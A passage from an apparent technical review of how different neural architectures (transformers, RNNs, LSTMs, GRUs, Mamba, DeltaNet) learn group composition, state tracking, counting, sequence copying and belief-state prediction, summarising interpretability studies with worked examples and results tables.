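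Marchetti and colleagues show that the theorem's assumptions hold for networks designed around group symmetries, for single fully connected layers and, to some extent, for ordinary deep networks. But the theorem doesn't directly apply to group multiplication, because changing a or b changes the answer. The correct score for a triple of a, b and candidate c does stay the same when all three change in a matching way, and Wu and colleagues' networks approximately learned this symmetry. The theorem assumes a symmetric network and doesn't explain why training would produce one.

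### Following the weights through training

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed training by extending their earlier work on modular addition to all finite groups. They proved that in a two-layer network with squared activations, each neuron almost surely ends up with one irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. Training increases a sum of products like the one in the margin argument. A neuron with a mixture of representations can be at equilibrium, but the equilibrium is unstable, and training from a random starting point has zero probability of reaching it.

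The theorem also shows that a neuron ends up using the matrices through a single input direction and a single output direction, even though it could combine all their entries freely (16 in a 4 × 4 matrix). The directions for a, b and the answer fit together. The neurons in Wu and colleagues' ρ-set circuits have exactly this form, although they use ReLU. But the theorem doesn't require the directions to belong to a ρ-set, so it doesn't predict cosets.

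It also doesn't predict which representations the ReLU networks preferred. In He and colleagues' experiments on S₄, more neurons learned the larger representations, because random starting weights contain more of them. But Chughtai and colleagues' networks never used the largest representation of S₅, possibly because they had only 128 neurons. He and colleagues used very wide networks, where the number of neurons in a circuit matters less.

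He and colleagues assume that the network trains on the whole multiplication table and starts with scores close to zero. Their main theorem uses an approximation to the loss that is accurate for a limited period of training. Their proof that the resulting network is always right covers only a class of commutative groups, such as addition with an odd modulus. For other groups they rely on experiments. The theorem doesn't explain grokking, because no pairs are held out.

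### Do these explanations cover other architectures?

Morwani and colleagues' theorem and He and colleagues' theorem both cover the simplest convolutional network, a two-token filter followed by squaring, because it is equivalent to the feedforward network. They don't cover deeper convolutional networks, attention, or recurrent networks with tanh. Attention multiplies activations in a different way, and a recurrent network applies its nonlinear function to the first element before the second arrives.

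Some evidence suggests that the solution depends more on the task than on the learning system. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) studied a learning method that uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent. It also learned modular arithmetic, with features that can carry out the Fourier algorithm. The result covers only modular arithmetic, but it makes it less likely that the algorithm depends on some detail of feedforward networks.

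Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used the task's symmetry to predict which subspace a network's input vectors should end up in. For S₅, the smallest suitable subspace has 16 of the 120 available dimensions, one for each entry in a faithful 4 × 4 representation. At a random starting point, about 13% of the vectors' squared length lies in this subspace. After normal training, the median across 20 feedforward networks was 90.5%, and all 20 favoured the standard representation. Eight of the networks stayed between 33% and 58% but still generalised.

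When Jeong and colleagues restricted the input vectors to this subspace from the start, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. Similar restrictions worked on twelve groups and in transformers with one to twelve layers. Random subspaces of the same size didn't help. These experiments show that transformers can use the predicted subspace, but not that they would find it without the restriction.

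If a network's inputs are restricted to the sign representation, it can distinguish only even permutations from odd ones, which leaves 60 equally likely answers in S₅. Its accuracy over all pairs therefore can't exceed one in 60, whether the later layers use attention, recurrence or convolution. Under restrictions of this kind, six-layer transformers levelled off at the same accuracies as feedforward networks.

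## Composing a long sequence: running state or parallel tree

Multiplying two elements takes one operation. For a longer sequence, the order in which a network combines the elements is part of its algorithm.

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and a network has to apply eight swaps: s, t, t, s, s, t, s, t. As before, s swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and t swaps those in places 2 and 3. A recurrent network can store the current order in its hidden state and update it after each swap, which takes eight steps:

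ABC → BAC → BCA → BAC → ABC → BAC → BCA → CBA → CAB

A deep network that receives the whole sequence at once can combine neighbours instead, which takes three rounds:

| Round | Results |
|---|---|
| Start | s, t, t, s, s, t, s, t |
| 1 | backward cycle, forward cycle, backward cycle, backward cycle |
| 2 | identity, forward cycle |
| 3 | forward cycle |

The forward cycle turns ABC into CAB, so both methods give the same answer. The tree works because regrouping a product doesn't change it. Doubling the sequence length doubles the number of recurrent steps but adds only one round to the tree.

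These are different abstract algorithms because they compute different intermediate results. For example, only the tree computes the product of the last four swaps separately. An interchange intervention on that product could distinguish a network that uses a tree from one that keeps a running state.

### How much width and depth the task requires

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compared what three kinds of network need in order to multiply k elements of a finite group.

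A two-layer feedforward network adds up its weighted inputs before applying a single nonlinear function. To multiply k quantities, it has to build the product out of powers of sums. For three quantities,

xyz = [(x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ + (x − y − z)³] / 24

Each cube takes one neuron, and each further input doubles the number of neurons, from 4 for three inputs to 128 for eight. No sum of fewer powers gives the same product. For adding k numbers modulo 11, the full construction has 5(k + 1)2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons, which is 30 for two numbers and 5,760 for eight. Marchetti and colleagues checked this growth in 2,205 training runs with different group sizes, widths and sequence lengths. The width needed for near-perfect learning grew roughly in line with the formula, although narrower networks often found good partial solutions.

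A recurrent network can avoid this growth by reusing a network that multiplies two elements. At each step, its state-to-state weights read out the product so far and feed it back as the left-hand element. The necessary width is on the order of |G|^1.5, where |G| is the number of elements in the group, regardless of k. A multilayer network can reuse the same two-element network in a tree with log₂ k layers. In both constructions, the weights that carry a product from one stage to the next mix only parts that belong to the same irreducible representation.

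The evidence that training finds these solutions differs between the three networks:

| Network | How it multiplies k elements | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer feedforward | all at once, with width exponential in k | a theory of training, plus experiments |
| Recurrent | one at a time, in k steps | one experiment, which partly matches the construction |
| Multilayer feedforward | in pairs, in log₂ k layers | none; the solution is constructed by hand |

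Marchetti and colleagues derived that the two-layer network learns one irreducible representation at a time, under assumptions that include very small starting weights. The order depends on how the inputs encode the group elements. If each element has its own input unit, the network learns lower-dimensional representations first, and this bias is stronger for longer sequences. In the formula that sets the order, a one-dimensional representation scores twice as high as a four-dimensional one for products of two elements and 128 times as high for products of eight.

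Marchetti and colleagues describe this as a form of strong universality. But the result is about the order in which a network learns its features, and two networks could learn features in the same order and still have different circuits.

In the recurrent experiment, the networks added pairs of numbers, summing the first numbers and the second numbers separately with the same modulus. The trained networks learned irreducible representations one at a time, and their state-to-state weights separated approximately into the predicted blocks. Adding these pairs is commutative, so the experiment can't show whether recurrent networks learn the same kind of solution when order matters. The claim that all three networks compose through irreducible representations is therefore well supported only for the two-layer network.

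### Two mechanisms in transformer language models

Trained transformers provide direct evidence. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations from S₃ or S₅. After each permutation, the model had to predict the product so far.

A transformer could compose a sequence of permutations in at least three ways. It could pass a running state from one position to the next, one layer at a time, or use a shortcut that needs the same few layers for any length. It could also combine neighbouring blocks in a tree, so that the vector at each position covers the last 2 permutations, then the last 4, then the last 8. The tree needs seven layers for 100 permutations, and Pythia-160M has twelve.

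The remaining possibility is to work out the parity of the product first and use a tree for the rest. A permutation is odd or even depending on how many swaps produce it, and the parity of a product depends only on how many of its factors are odd. Attention can gather that information from all positions at once. In the eight-swap example, every factor is odd, so the product is even and only three of the six possible answers remain.

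Some of the trained models matched the plain tree and others matched the version that starts with parity. Li and colleagues found no evidence of a running state or of a complete shortcut. Several tests separated the two groups:

| Test | Tree | Parity, then tree |
|---|---|---|
| Reading parity with a linear probe | fails, or succeeds only at the last layer | succeeds from early layers on |
| Highest score for a head that favours odd permutations, in S₃ | 3% | 90% |
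| Highest score for such a head, in S₅ | 6% | 84% |
| Sequences longer than those the model handles correctly | parity and product fail at the same length | parity stays correct for longer |
| Order of learning | parity and product improve together | parity first, then the product |

An attention head's score is the share of sequence lengths at which the head puts significantly more weight on odd permutations than on even ones.

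Li and colleagues also ran a model on two sequences that differed only in their first permutation. During the second run, they restored one layer's activations from the first run at every position up to some point, and checked whether the answer changed back. In a tree, information about the first permutation moves towards the end of the sequence in jumps that double with each layer. The stretch that has to be restored should therefore grow exponentially from layer to layer, as it did in the tree models.

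The parity-first models showed the same pattern when the two products had the same parity. When the parities differed, restoring activations beyond the early layers left the model with an answer of the wrong parity. By then, the last position had already received the parity of the altered sequence.

These tests are good at ruling out algorithms, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass the tests for an algorithm without using it. The tree models' attention patterns looked like trees, but with redundant and crossing branches. It is also unclear how the parity-first models combine the information that parity leaves out, and Li and colleagues suspect a brittle method that relies partly on memorisation. That could explain why these models generally did less well on longer sequences.

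Models with the same architecture sometimes learned the tree and sometimes the parity-first version. Changing only the order of the training data could switch a model from one to the other. GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Pythia models pretrained on text tended to learn the tree, while those that started from random weights tended to learn the parity-first version. Training a model to predict parity before the full task made it more likely to learn the parity-first version.

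This is a larger difference than the varying frequencies in modular addition, because the models compute different intermediate results. Weak universality holds across these transformers only if "some kind of tree" counts as one family of algorithms. Parity-first models on S₃ represented the six products as the corners of a triangular prism, with parity along its length, but even they differed in which even product they paired with which odd one.

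### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A tree needs another layer each time the sequence doubles in length, but a trained transformer has a fixed number of layers. For S₃, a shortcut avoids this problem. Suppose each element of the sequence is either the swap s or the forward cycle r. Count each r as +1 if an even number of swaps came before it and as −1 otherwise. The total modulo 3 and the parity of the number of swaps determine the product. For r, s, r, r, s, the total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and the number of swaps is even, so the product is the backward cycle.

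This calculation takes the same number of stages however long the sequence is. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) explains that fixed-depth circuits with gates for modular counting can do the same for every solvable group (roughly, one built from commutative pieces). The group of all permutations of a set is solvable for sets of up to four items, but S₅, the group for five items, isn't.

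Complexity theorists describe the resulting limit using two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. NC¹ allows circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, as a tree's does. Common mathematical models of a fixed-depth transformer stay within TC⁰, while composing permutations in S₅ is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If the classes differ, no such transformer can compose S₅ sequences of every length.

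Most researchers expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but the question still seems to be open. *Olmo Hybrid* (April 2026) treats the difference as a standard conjecture. AI systems have since settled other major questions in complexity theory. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, discusses a proof that the algebraic classes VP and VNP differ and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long some problems take to solve. Neither result decides whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

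The limits also depend on how one models attention. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), a fixed-depth transformer can't compute parity if each head attends to only one position. If heads can average over positions, the known limit is TC⁰, which includes parity. All of these results concern sequences that grow without bound, so they don't rule out a twelve-layer model that composes 100 permutations.

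### Why recurrence is not always enough

Many state-space models are subject to the limit even though, like other recurrent networks, they take one step per token. *Olmo Hybrid* recounts a 2024 result by Merrill and colleagues that Mamba and an earlier state-space model, S4, also stay within TC⁰. Mamba's transition matrix A is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier. Multiplying by 2 and then by 3 has the same effect as multiplying by 3 and then by 2, so the multipliers alone can't record the order of the inputs.

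Mamba has trouble with parity for a different reason, since parity doesn't depend on order. A state that starts at 1 can track parity by changing sign whenever the input bit is 1, so the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives −1, −1, 1, −1. Mamba's multipliers are never negative, so they can shrink the state but not reverse its sign. According to *Mahalanobis-Based Multi-Head Attention for Complex State Propagation* (2026), Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that a linear recurrence with a diagonal matrix, no negative multipliers and finite precision can't solve parity. Counting the ones doesn't help, because a finite-precision number can't hold an unlimited count.

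Allowing negative multipliers lets Mamba track parity. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) predicts that one layer of this modified Mamba can track only parity, while two layers can also count modulo 4. One layer tracks the last binary digit of the count, and the other changes sign whenever that digit returns to 0. In experiments, two-layer networks tracked one count modulo 2 and another modulo 4 at the same time.

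Multiplying by a complex number of size 1 rotates the state, so the recurrence can add angles as the rotation algorithm for modular addition does. It can do this throughout the sequence without a nonlinear function between steps. Designers had dropped complex transitions from earlier Mamba models because they hadn't helped with language, but *Mamba-3* (2026) reintroduced them to improve state tracking. Its experiments covered parity and modular arithmetic but no group as hard as S₅.

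A single layer can track order-sensitive permutations only if its transition matrix mixes the numbers in the state. DeltaNet's matrix, I − βkkᵀ, does this. Suppose the state is (5, 7, 9) and the key k is (1, −1, 0)/√2. With β = 1, the new state is (6, 6, 9), which loses the order of the first two numbers. With β = 2, it is (7, 5, 9), which swaps them. β is usually limited to 1, but allowing values up to 2 lets the matrix have a negative eigenvalue, so DeltaNet can apply swaps. The same kind of change lets Mamba compute parity.

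A single matrix of this form can perform only one swap, while some permutations in S₅ need four. *M²RNN* (2026) cites work showing that a product of four such matrices per token is enough for S₅. *Olmo Hybrid* reports that these more expressive recurrences clearly outperform transformers on A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects.

Negative eigenvalues aren't strictly necessary if the matrices aren't diagonal. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes two matrices with only non-negative eigenvalues whose product is a rotation by 60°. A network that alternates between them returns to its starting state after six pairs, so it can track some repeating patterns. Without negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet can handle every task in which no input makes the state cycle, and some tasks in which an input does make it cycle.

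The theory therefore doesn't draw its line between recurrence and attention. On exact tracking over unlimited lengths, Mamba has more in common with a transformer than with an LSTM, whose nonlinear updates have neither of Mamba's restrictions. Experiments by Jiang are consistent with this. The networks trained on sequences of 40 tokens and then had to handle 120:

| Network | Parity | S₃ | Bracket depth |
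|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 61.6% |
| Mamba | 77.3% | 48.2% | 52.4% |
| Transformer | 66.6% | 42.1% | 37.4% |

A network that got the first 40 tokens right and guessed the rest would average 66.7% on parity and 44.4% on S₃. The Transformer's scores are close to these figures, so it probably learned a method that works only up to the length it trained on. Mamba did better on parity but also fell far short of the LSTM, even though it was almost perfect at the training length.

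### Where the answer becomes readable

If recurrent networks update a state and transformers build a tree, the answer might become readable at different depths. Jiang fitted linear probes after each of the four layers in five architectures. The scores below average four seeds, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect accuracy:

| Network | Parity, third layer | S₃, third layer | Bracket depth, first layer |
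|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Mamba | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GRU | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

By the last layer, every network scored at least 0.91 on parity and S₃. On parity, readable information built up gradually across the layers of the average Transformer, while in the LSTM most of it appeared only in the last layer. On brackets, the depth was readable almost immediately in the Transformer and one layer later in the LSTM. Bracket depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so attention can compute it by averaging over the sequence. All four heads in the Transformer's first layer did approximately this.

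Jiang has since retitled the paper, and the current version presents this reversal only as the observation that motivated the study. Individual Transformers varied widely around the average, scoring from 0.27 to 0.95 on parity at the third layer. The GRU doesn't show the same pattern as the LSTM, partly because one of its four seeds had already solved parity in the first layer. On S₃, the Transformer and Mamba-2 score almost the same at all four layers: 0.18, 0.29, 0.46 and 0.91 for the Transformer, and 0.18, 0.28, 0.44 and 0.95 for Mamba-2.

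That similarity doesn't show that both use a tree. Combining blocks in pairs through four layers covers only 16 permutations, but the sequences had 40. The Transformer must therefore combine more than two blocks in some layers or use part of the S₃ shortcut, and we can't tell which from the probes.

Jiang also tested whether the reversal could predict the profiles of new tasks. Before training the networks, Jiang predicted a score for each task, averaged over layers. For arithmetic with carrying, the predicted score was below 0.50, but the actual score was 0.94 for the Transformer and nearly 1 for Mamba. On each of two other tasks, the prediction held for only one architecture. No prediction held for both, and Jiang dropped the claim that the type of task determines the profile.

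A network's training task can matter more than its architecture. In one experiment, all the networks read the same bracket sequences, but some were trained to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and others the nesting depth. Jiang probed every network for the type of that bracket, at positions where simple counts didn't help predict it. At the third layer, the probes were right 96% of the time in Transformers trained on bracket type and 80% in Mambas trained on the same task. In networks trained on depth, they were right 54% of the time in Transformers and 50% in Mambas, where chance was 50%.

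A follow-up with 1.4-billion-parameter models shows that a difference in how well two models have learned a task can look like an effect of architecture. In a first attempt, the models had learned the task to different degrees, and probe accuracy was near chance in Pythia and 81% in Mamba. When Jiang compared them at similar task accuracy, every probe scored between 84% and 87%.

Comparing whole architectures also hides what their components do. Jiang trained versions of Mamba without the short convolution, which covers four tokens and makes up about half a percent of the parameters. Accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points on S₃, the task where the order of neighbouring tokens matters most, and by 6.8 on parity. It rose by 4.0 points on brackets, but that change was not statistically significant. The convolution may combine a few neighbouring permutations before they reach the state, much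 like the first rounds of a tree, which would explain the larger drop on S₃. If so, Mamba mixes the two methods, but the ablation alone can't confirm this.

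## Counting, copying and prediction: what each network keeps in memory

A network composing permutations needs to remember only the product so far, whether it updates that product step by step or builds it in a tree. Other tasks leave more choice about what to remember. To reproduce a quantity, a network could keep one or two running numbers, or keep none and recount the input each time. Such tasks are a good place to look for different algorithms, because a recurrent network must fit everything it will need into its hidden state, while a transformer can reread earlier tokens.

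### Counting a quantity and giving it back

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) borrowed a task from research on people whose language has no number words. The network reads between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens (D) and then a trigger token (T). It must answer with the same number of response tokens (R), followed by an end token (E). For three items, the full sequence is D D D T R R R E. GRUs, LSTMs and small transformers all exceeded 99% accuracy in tests that included four quantities missing from the training data.

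At least three programs would produce this behaviour:

- The up-down program keeps one count. It adds 1 for each demonstration, subtracts 1 for each response and stops at zero.
- The up-up program keeps one count of demonstrations and another of responses, and stops when they are equal.
- The recounting program keeps no count. At every step it goes back over the whole sequence, gives each demonstration a value of +1 and each response −1, and adds them up.

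The up-down and up-up programs also need to record whether the trigger has appeared.

Interchange interventions can distinguish these programs. Suppose a network has read D D D in one run and D T R in another, where it is about to stop. If it keeps a single count, moving that count from the first run to the second replaces 0 with 3, and the network should give three more responses. If it counts demonstrations and responses separately, moving the demonstration count leaves the response count at 1, and the network should give only two more.

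Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where each count might be, with 10,000 interventions to learn the rotation and others to test it. An intervention succeeded only if every later token matched the program's prediction. The table shows success rates for two versions of the task, one with separate tokens for demonstrations and responses and one that uses the same token for both:

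| Network | Tokens | Single count | Count of demonstrations | Count of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | separate | 95% | 48% | 42% |
| LSTM | separate | 99% | 54% | 54% |
| GRU | same | 37% | 25% | 40% |
| LSTM | same | 96% | 86% | 80% |

With separate tokens, both recurrent networks clearly match the up-down program. When the tokens are the same, the LSTM still fits it best, but the GRU matches neither program.

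Plots of the GRU's hidden state suggest what changed. With separate tokens, the state moves along a line as the GRU reads the demonstrations, jumps sideways at the trigger and then moves back. With a shared token, it jumps to the start of a parallel line and keeps moving in the same direction, at a speed that depends on the quantity. Grant and colleagues wrote a fourth program for this pattern, in which the response phase always covers a distance of 20, so with five items each response would cover 4. But this program predicted only 58% of the interventions, so the GRU's algorithm remains unclear.

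When they then allowed any invertible linear map instead of a rotation, success rates in the same GRU rose above 95% for both the up-down and the up-up program. A rotation keeps the program's variables at right angles to one another, but a general linear map lets them overlap, so it can construct the single count as the difference between the other two. This is an example of the problem Geiger and colleagues describe, in which looser rules for mapping a network onto an algorithm allow too many claims about what the network represents. The test still distinguished between programs to some extent, since the fourth program reached only 89%.

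The high score for the up-up program implies that the GRU must also keep some trace of the original total. Five demonstrations and two responses leave three responses to go, and so do four demonstrations and one response. A state that held only the number remaining couldn't distinguish these cases, and applying an invertible map to that state can't add the missing information.

Even where the up-down program fits well, the count differs somewhat from an integer in a computer. In GRUs, interventions failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart. The failures with large numbers may have occurred because the networks saw more small quantities in training. The count is also spread over many units. In an LSTM with 20 units, two closely followed the count, but swapping both had the predicted effect only 40% of the time. Swapping along one learned direction succeeded 83% of the time.

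### Why the small transformers recount

The main transformers had two layers with one attention head each. Two layers are too few for a running count, because a count passed from each position to the next can advance only one position per layer. Counting twenty items this way would need about twenty layers.

Grant and colleagues confirmed that the transformers kept no such summary. After the first layer, they replaced the entire residual stream vector at the latest position with one from a different sequence. Replacing the whole state of a recurrent network would make it continue as if it had read the other sequence, but the transformers continued with their original sequence in 96% of trials. When they searched for a single count, as in the up-down program, the success rate was only 11% to 13%.

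The recounting program fits much better. As a simplified example of how attention can carry it out, suppose the last response gives equal weight to every token, and each demonstration (D) has a value of +1 and each response (R) a value of −1. After D D R the average is 1/3, so the network should continue. After D D R R it is 0, so the network should stop. Attention computes an average instead of a sum, but both reach zero at the same point. In a one-layer transformer with no information about positions, adding the contribution of an extra token to this calculation moved the stopping point exactly as predicted in every trial.

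The two-layer transformers had information about positions, and some used it. The trigger's position indicates the quantity, so a network can partly avoid counting. In 80% of trials, changing a token's value had the effect predicted by the recounting program. The figure was 93.5% for transformers trained with filler tokens scattered among the demonstrations, which made position a less reliable indicator of the quantity.

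The recurrent networks and the transformers therefore use different abstract algorithms, even though their behaviour is almost identical. This is stronger evidence of divergence than a low similarity score, because the same kind of intervention has opposite effects on the two. But it comes from very shallow transformers on a task where order doesn't matter. Recounting works because the tokens' contributions can be added in any order, which isn't true of permutations. A transformer could keep a running count by writing it out as text and reading it back, but in this task the responses are all identical, so they can't record the count.

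### Copying a sequence with layers of different sizes

To copy a sequence, a network must keep every token and its position, rather than the single number it needs for counting. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. While repeating them, the GRUs received each output as the next input.

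They expected each position to have its own linear subspace, a set of directions reserved for the token in that position. Replacing the contents of the third subspace should then change only the third token. When that failed for many networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Neither scheme worked for the narrowest networks, so they examined the GRU's gates and proposed a third, in which the same directions hold every token and the size of a token's vector indicates its position.

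Two tokens are enough to show how this works. Let A be the vector (1, 0) and B the vector (0, 1). The network stores the first token at full size and the second at 0.4 of its size:

| Sequence | Stored state |
|---|---|
| A A | (1.4, 0) |
| A B | (1, 0.4) |
| B A | (0.4, 1) |
| B B | (0, 1.4) |

To repeat A B, the network outputs the token with the larger coordinate, which is A. It then receives A as input and subtracts it, leaving (0, 0.4), so the next output is B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next. In longer sequences, the third token is scaled by 0.16, the fourth by 0.064, and so on. Each layer is larger than all the later layers combined, so the next token to output always has the largest coordinate.

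No linear probe can recover the second token from these states. As the first coordinate rises through 0, 0.4, 1 and 1.4, the second token alternates between B, A, B and A, but a linear probe has only one boundary between A and B. Changing the second token is still easy if we know its scale. Adding 0.4 × (A − B) to the state for A B gives (1.4, 0), the state for A A.

Csordás and colleagues tested this in the trained GRUs by learning a vector for each token and a scale for each position. The table compares the success of these edits with the two linear schemes:

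| Width of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences copied correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Edits using one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Edits using one subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edits using onion layers | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The GRUs with widths of 48 and 64 match only the onion scheme. Giving each of the 270 combinations of token and position a separate direction would be hard in 64 dimensions, while the onion scheme needs only 30 directions at different sizes. The behavior of the gates supports this account. In the network with a width of 64, the gates close gradually and together, so each new token enters at a smaller scale. In the widest network, different gates shut sharply at different times, which freezes each token in its own part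 of the state.

The onion edits also worked in the wide networks, so their success doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues think the edits can imitate the wide networks' gates, which also close one after another. The stronger evidence for an onion code in the narrow networks is that the onion scheme succeeds there where the linear schemes fail.

A further experiment shows that two GRUs of the same width can store the same sequence in different ways. The researchers trained GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs during the repetition and so had no signal for which token to peel off. At a width of 64, these networks copied perfectly but stored pairs of tokens in linear subspaces. Edits based on pairs worked 95% of the time, while onion edits worked only 41% of the time.

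This matters for comparisons with transformers, because someone using only the usual probes might conclude that the narrow GRU had lost a sequence it was about to repeat almost perfectly. A linear probe recovered the full sequence from the GRU's final state only 1% of the time, and a small nonlinear probe 4%. A probe designed to peel off layers succeeded 97% of the time.

### Have onion codes appeared in large models?

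The narrow GRUs were an early counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent every feature as a direction. No one seems to have reported an onion code in a large language model so far. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists evidence for and against the hypothesis, and the GRU study is its only example of an onion code. The nonlinear codes it lists for language models mostly have other shapes, such as circles for the days of the week and spirals for numbers being added. Researchers can isolate a circle with a linear method because it lies in its own plane, whereas the layers of an onion code share the same directions.

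Csordás and colleagues suspect that onion codes could also arise in transformers and state-space models, but they didn't test either. Large language models have to fit many features into a limited residual stream, which could force them to compress information as a narrow GRU does. But an onion code suits a network that needs its memories in a fixed order. Language often requires a model to retrieve one word from the middle of a text, and a transformer can do this by attending to that word.

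A failed linear probe doesn't by itself show that a code is nonlinear. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The representation was linear, but the researchers had first looked for the wrong feature. Csordás and colleagues partly guarded against this mistake by testing pairs of tokens as well as single ones.

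### Beliefs about a hidden source

Unlike copying, prediction usually has no definite answer, so a language model has to estimate what comes next from incomplete evidence. Researchers study a simple form of this problem with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit tokens with probabilities that depend on those states. The best possible predictor keeps a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

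Consider a source with two hidden states, X and Y. It emits the token *a* with probability 0.8 in X and 0.2 in Y, and otherwise emits *b*. After each token, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. Suppose a predictor starts with a belief of 0.5 in each state and then sees an *a*:

1. Weigh each state by how well it predicted the token: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for X and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for Y.
2. Divide by the total, 0.5, to get 0.8 for X and 0.2 for Y.
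3. Allow for a possible change of state. The new belief in X is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which leaves 0.26 for Y.

The probability that the next token is *a* has now risen from 0.5 to 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. In general, if η is the row of beliefs and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a matrix with the probability of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state, the update is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

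Beliefs about two hidden states lie on a line, and beliefs about three lie in a triangle. Within the triangle, the beliefs a predictor can reach may form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) first reported such a fractal in the activations of a transformer trained only to predict the next token.

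Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the comparison to recurrent networks. They trained a transformer, an LSTM, a GRU and a plain recurrent network on each of four sources:

| Source | Kinds of token | Smallest model that can generate it |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | three ordinary hidden states |
| Bloch Walk | 4 | one quantum bit |
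| FRDN | 2 | one three-level quantum system |
| Moon | 3 | a three-dimensional model that is neither classical nor quantum |

The networks and training data are ordinary, and the quantum labels describe only the mathematics of the most compact belief state. For the last three sources, a model with ordinary hidden states would need an infinite number of them, but a few real numbers can hold the belief state.

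For each network, the researchers fitted one linear map, plus a constant, from the activations in all four layers to the correct beliefs. They checked whether the angles between the fitted beliefs matched the angles between the correct ones. For the transformer and the LSTM, R², the share of variation explained, was between 0.99 and 1.00 on Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon, compared with 0.36 to 0.88 for the beliefs of a simpler predictor that remembers only the last three tokens. The GRU and the plain recurrent network also represented the correct geometry on all four sources. The maps fitted untrained networks poorly, so the match isn't merely a result of having many activations.

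This is good evidence that the architectures share a representation, at least one that a linear map can read. But the task explains part of the agreement. In the two-state example, the probability of *a* is 0.2 + 0.6 × the belief in X, so a network that represents the next token's probability also represents the belief. A similar relationship holds for Mess3. FRDN is a harder test because the probability of one token can't determine a belief with three independent coordinates. To match that geometry, the networks have to keep information that affects only later tokens. Riechers and colleagues trained one network for each combination of source and architecture. They relied on linear fits, which don't show how the networks use the beliefs.

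### The same beliefs from different updates

A recurrent network could follow the update rule directly, because its hidden state already contains the previous belief when the next token arrives. An attention layer processes all positions at once, so it can't compute each belief from the one before it. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 gets around this.

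They found that attention treats each token as separate evidence. It starts from the belief a predictor would have with no context and adds a correction for each token, computed as if that token were the only one. Older tokens count for less because the source may have changed state since they were produced.

The two-state source shows how adding corrections differs from the correct update. One *a* raises the belief in X from 0.5 to 0.74, a correction of 0.24. One step later, that correction shrinks to 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192. After *a a*, the additive method therefore gives 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.192 = 0.932, while the correct update gives 0.835. After a third *a*, the additive method gives about 1.09, which is too large to be a probability.

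The transformer's activations showed both stages. After attention, they formed a fractal that closely matched the additive formula for a middle range of the source's settings. The feedforward neurons then stretched and compressed this fractal into the correct belief geometry. Comparing only the final activations with an LSTM's would miss the intermediate fractal, which distinguishes the additive method from the step-by-step update.

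The additive method also failed in a way the theory had predicted. Some versions of Mess3 tend to change state at every step, so a token's influence should alternate between positive and negative as it gets older. Attention weights can't be negative, and a transformer with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted less well. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, and the problem disappeared.

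Shared geometry therefore doesn't show that the networks share an update procedure. Piotrowski and colleagues didn't analyze the inner workings of a recurrent network, so recurrent networks may also use something other than the exact step-by-step rule. Deeper transformers may use other methods too. Riechers and colleagues expect the way an architecture implements the update to affect how it handles sequences unlike its training data.

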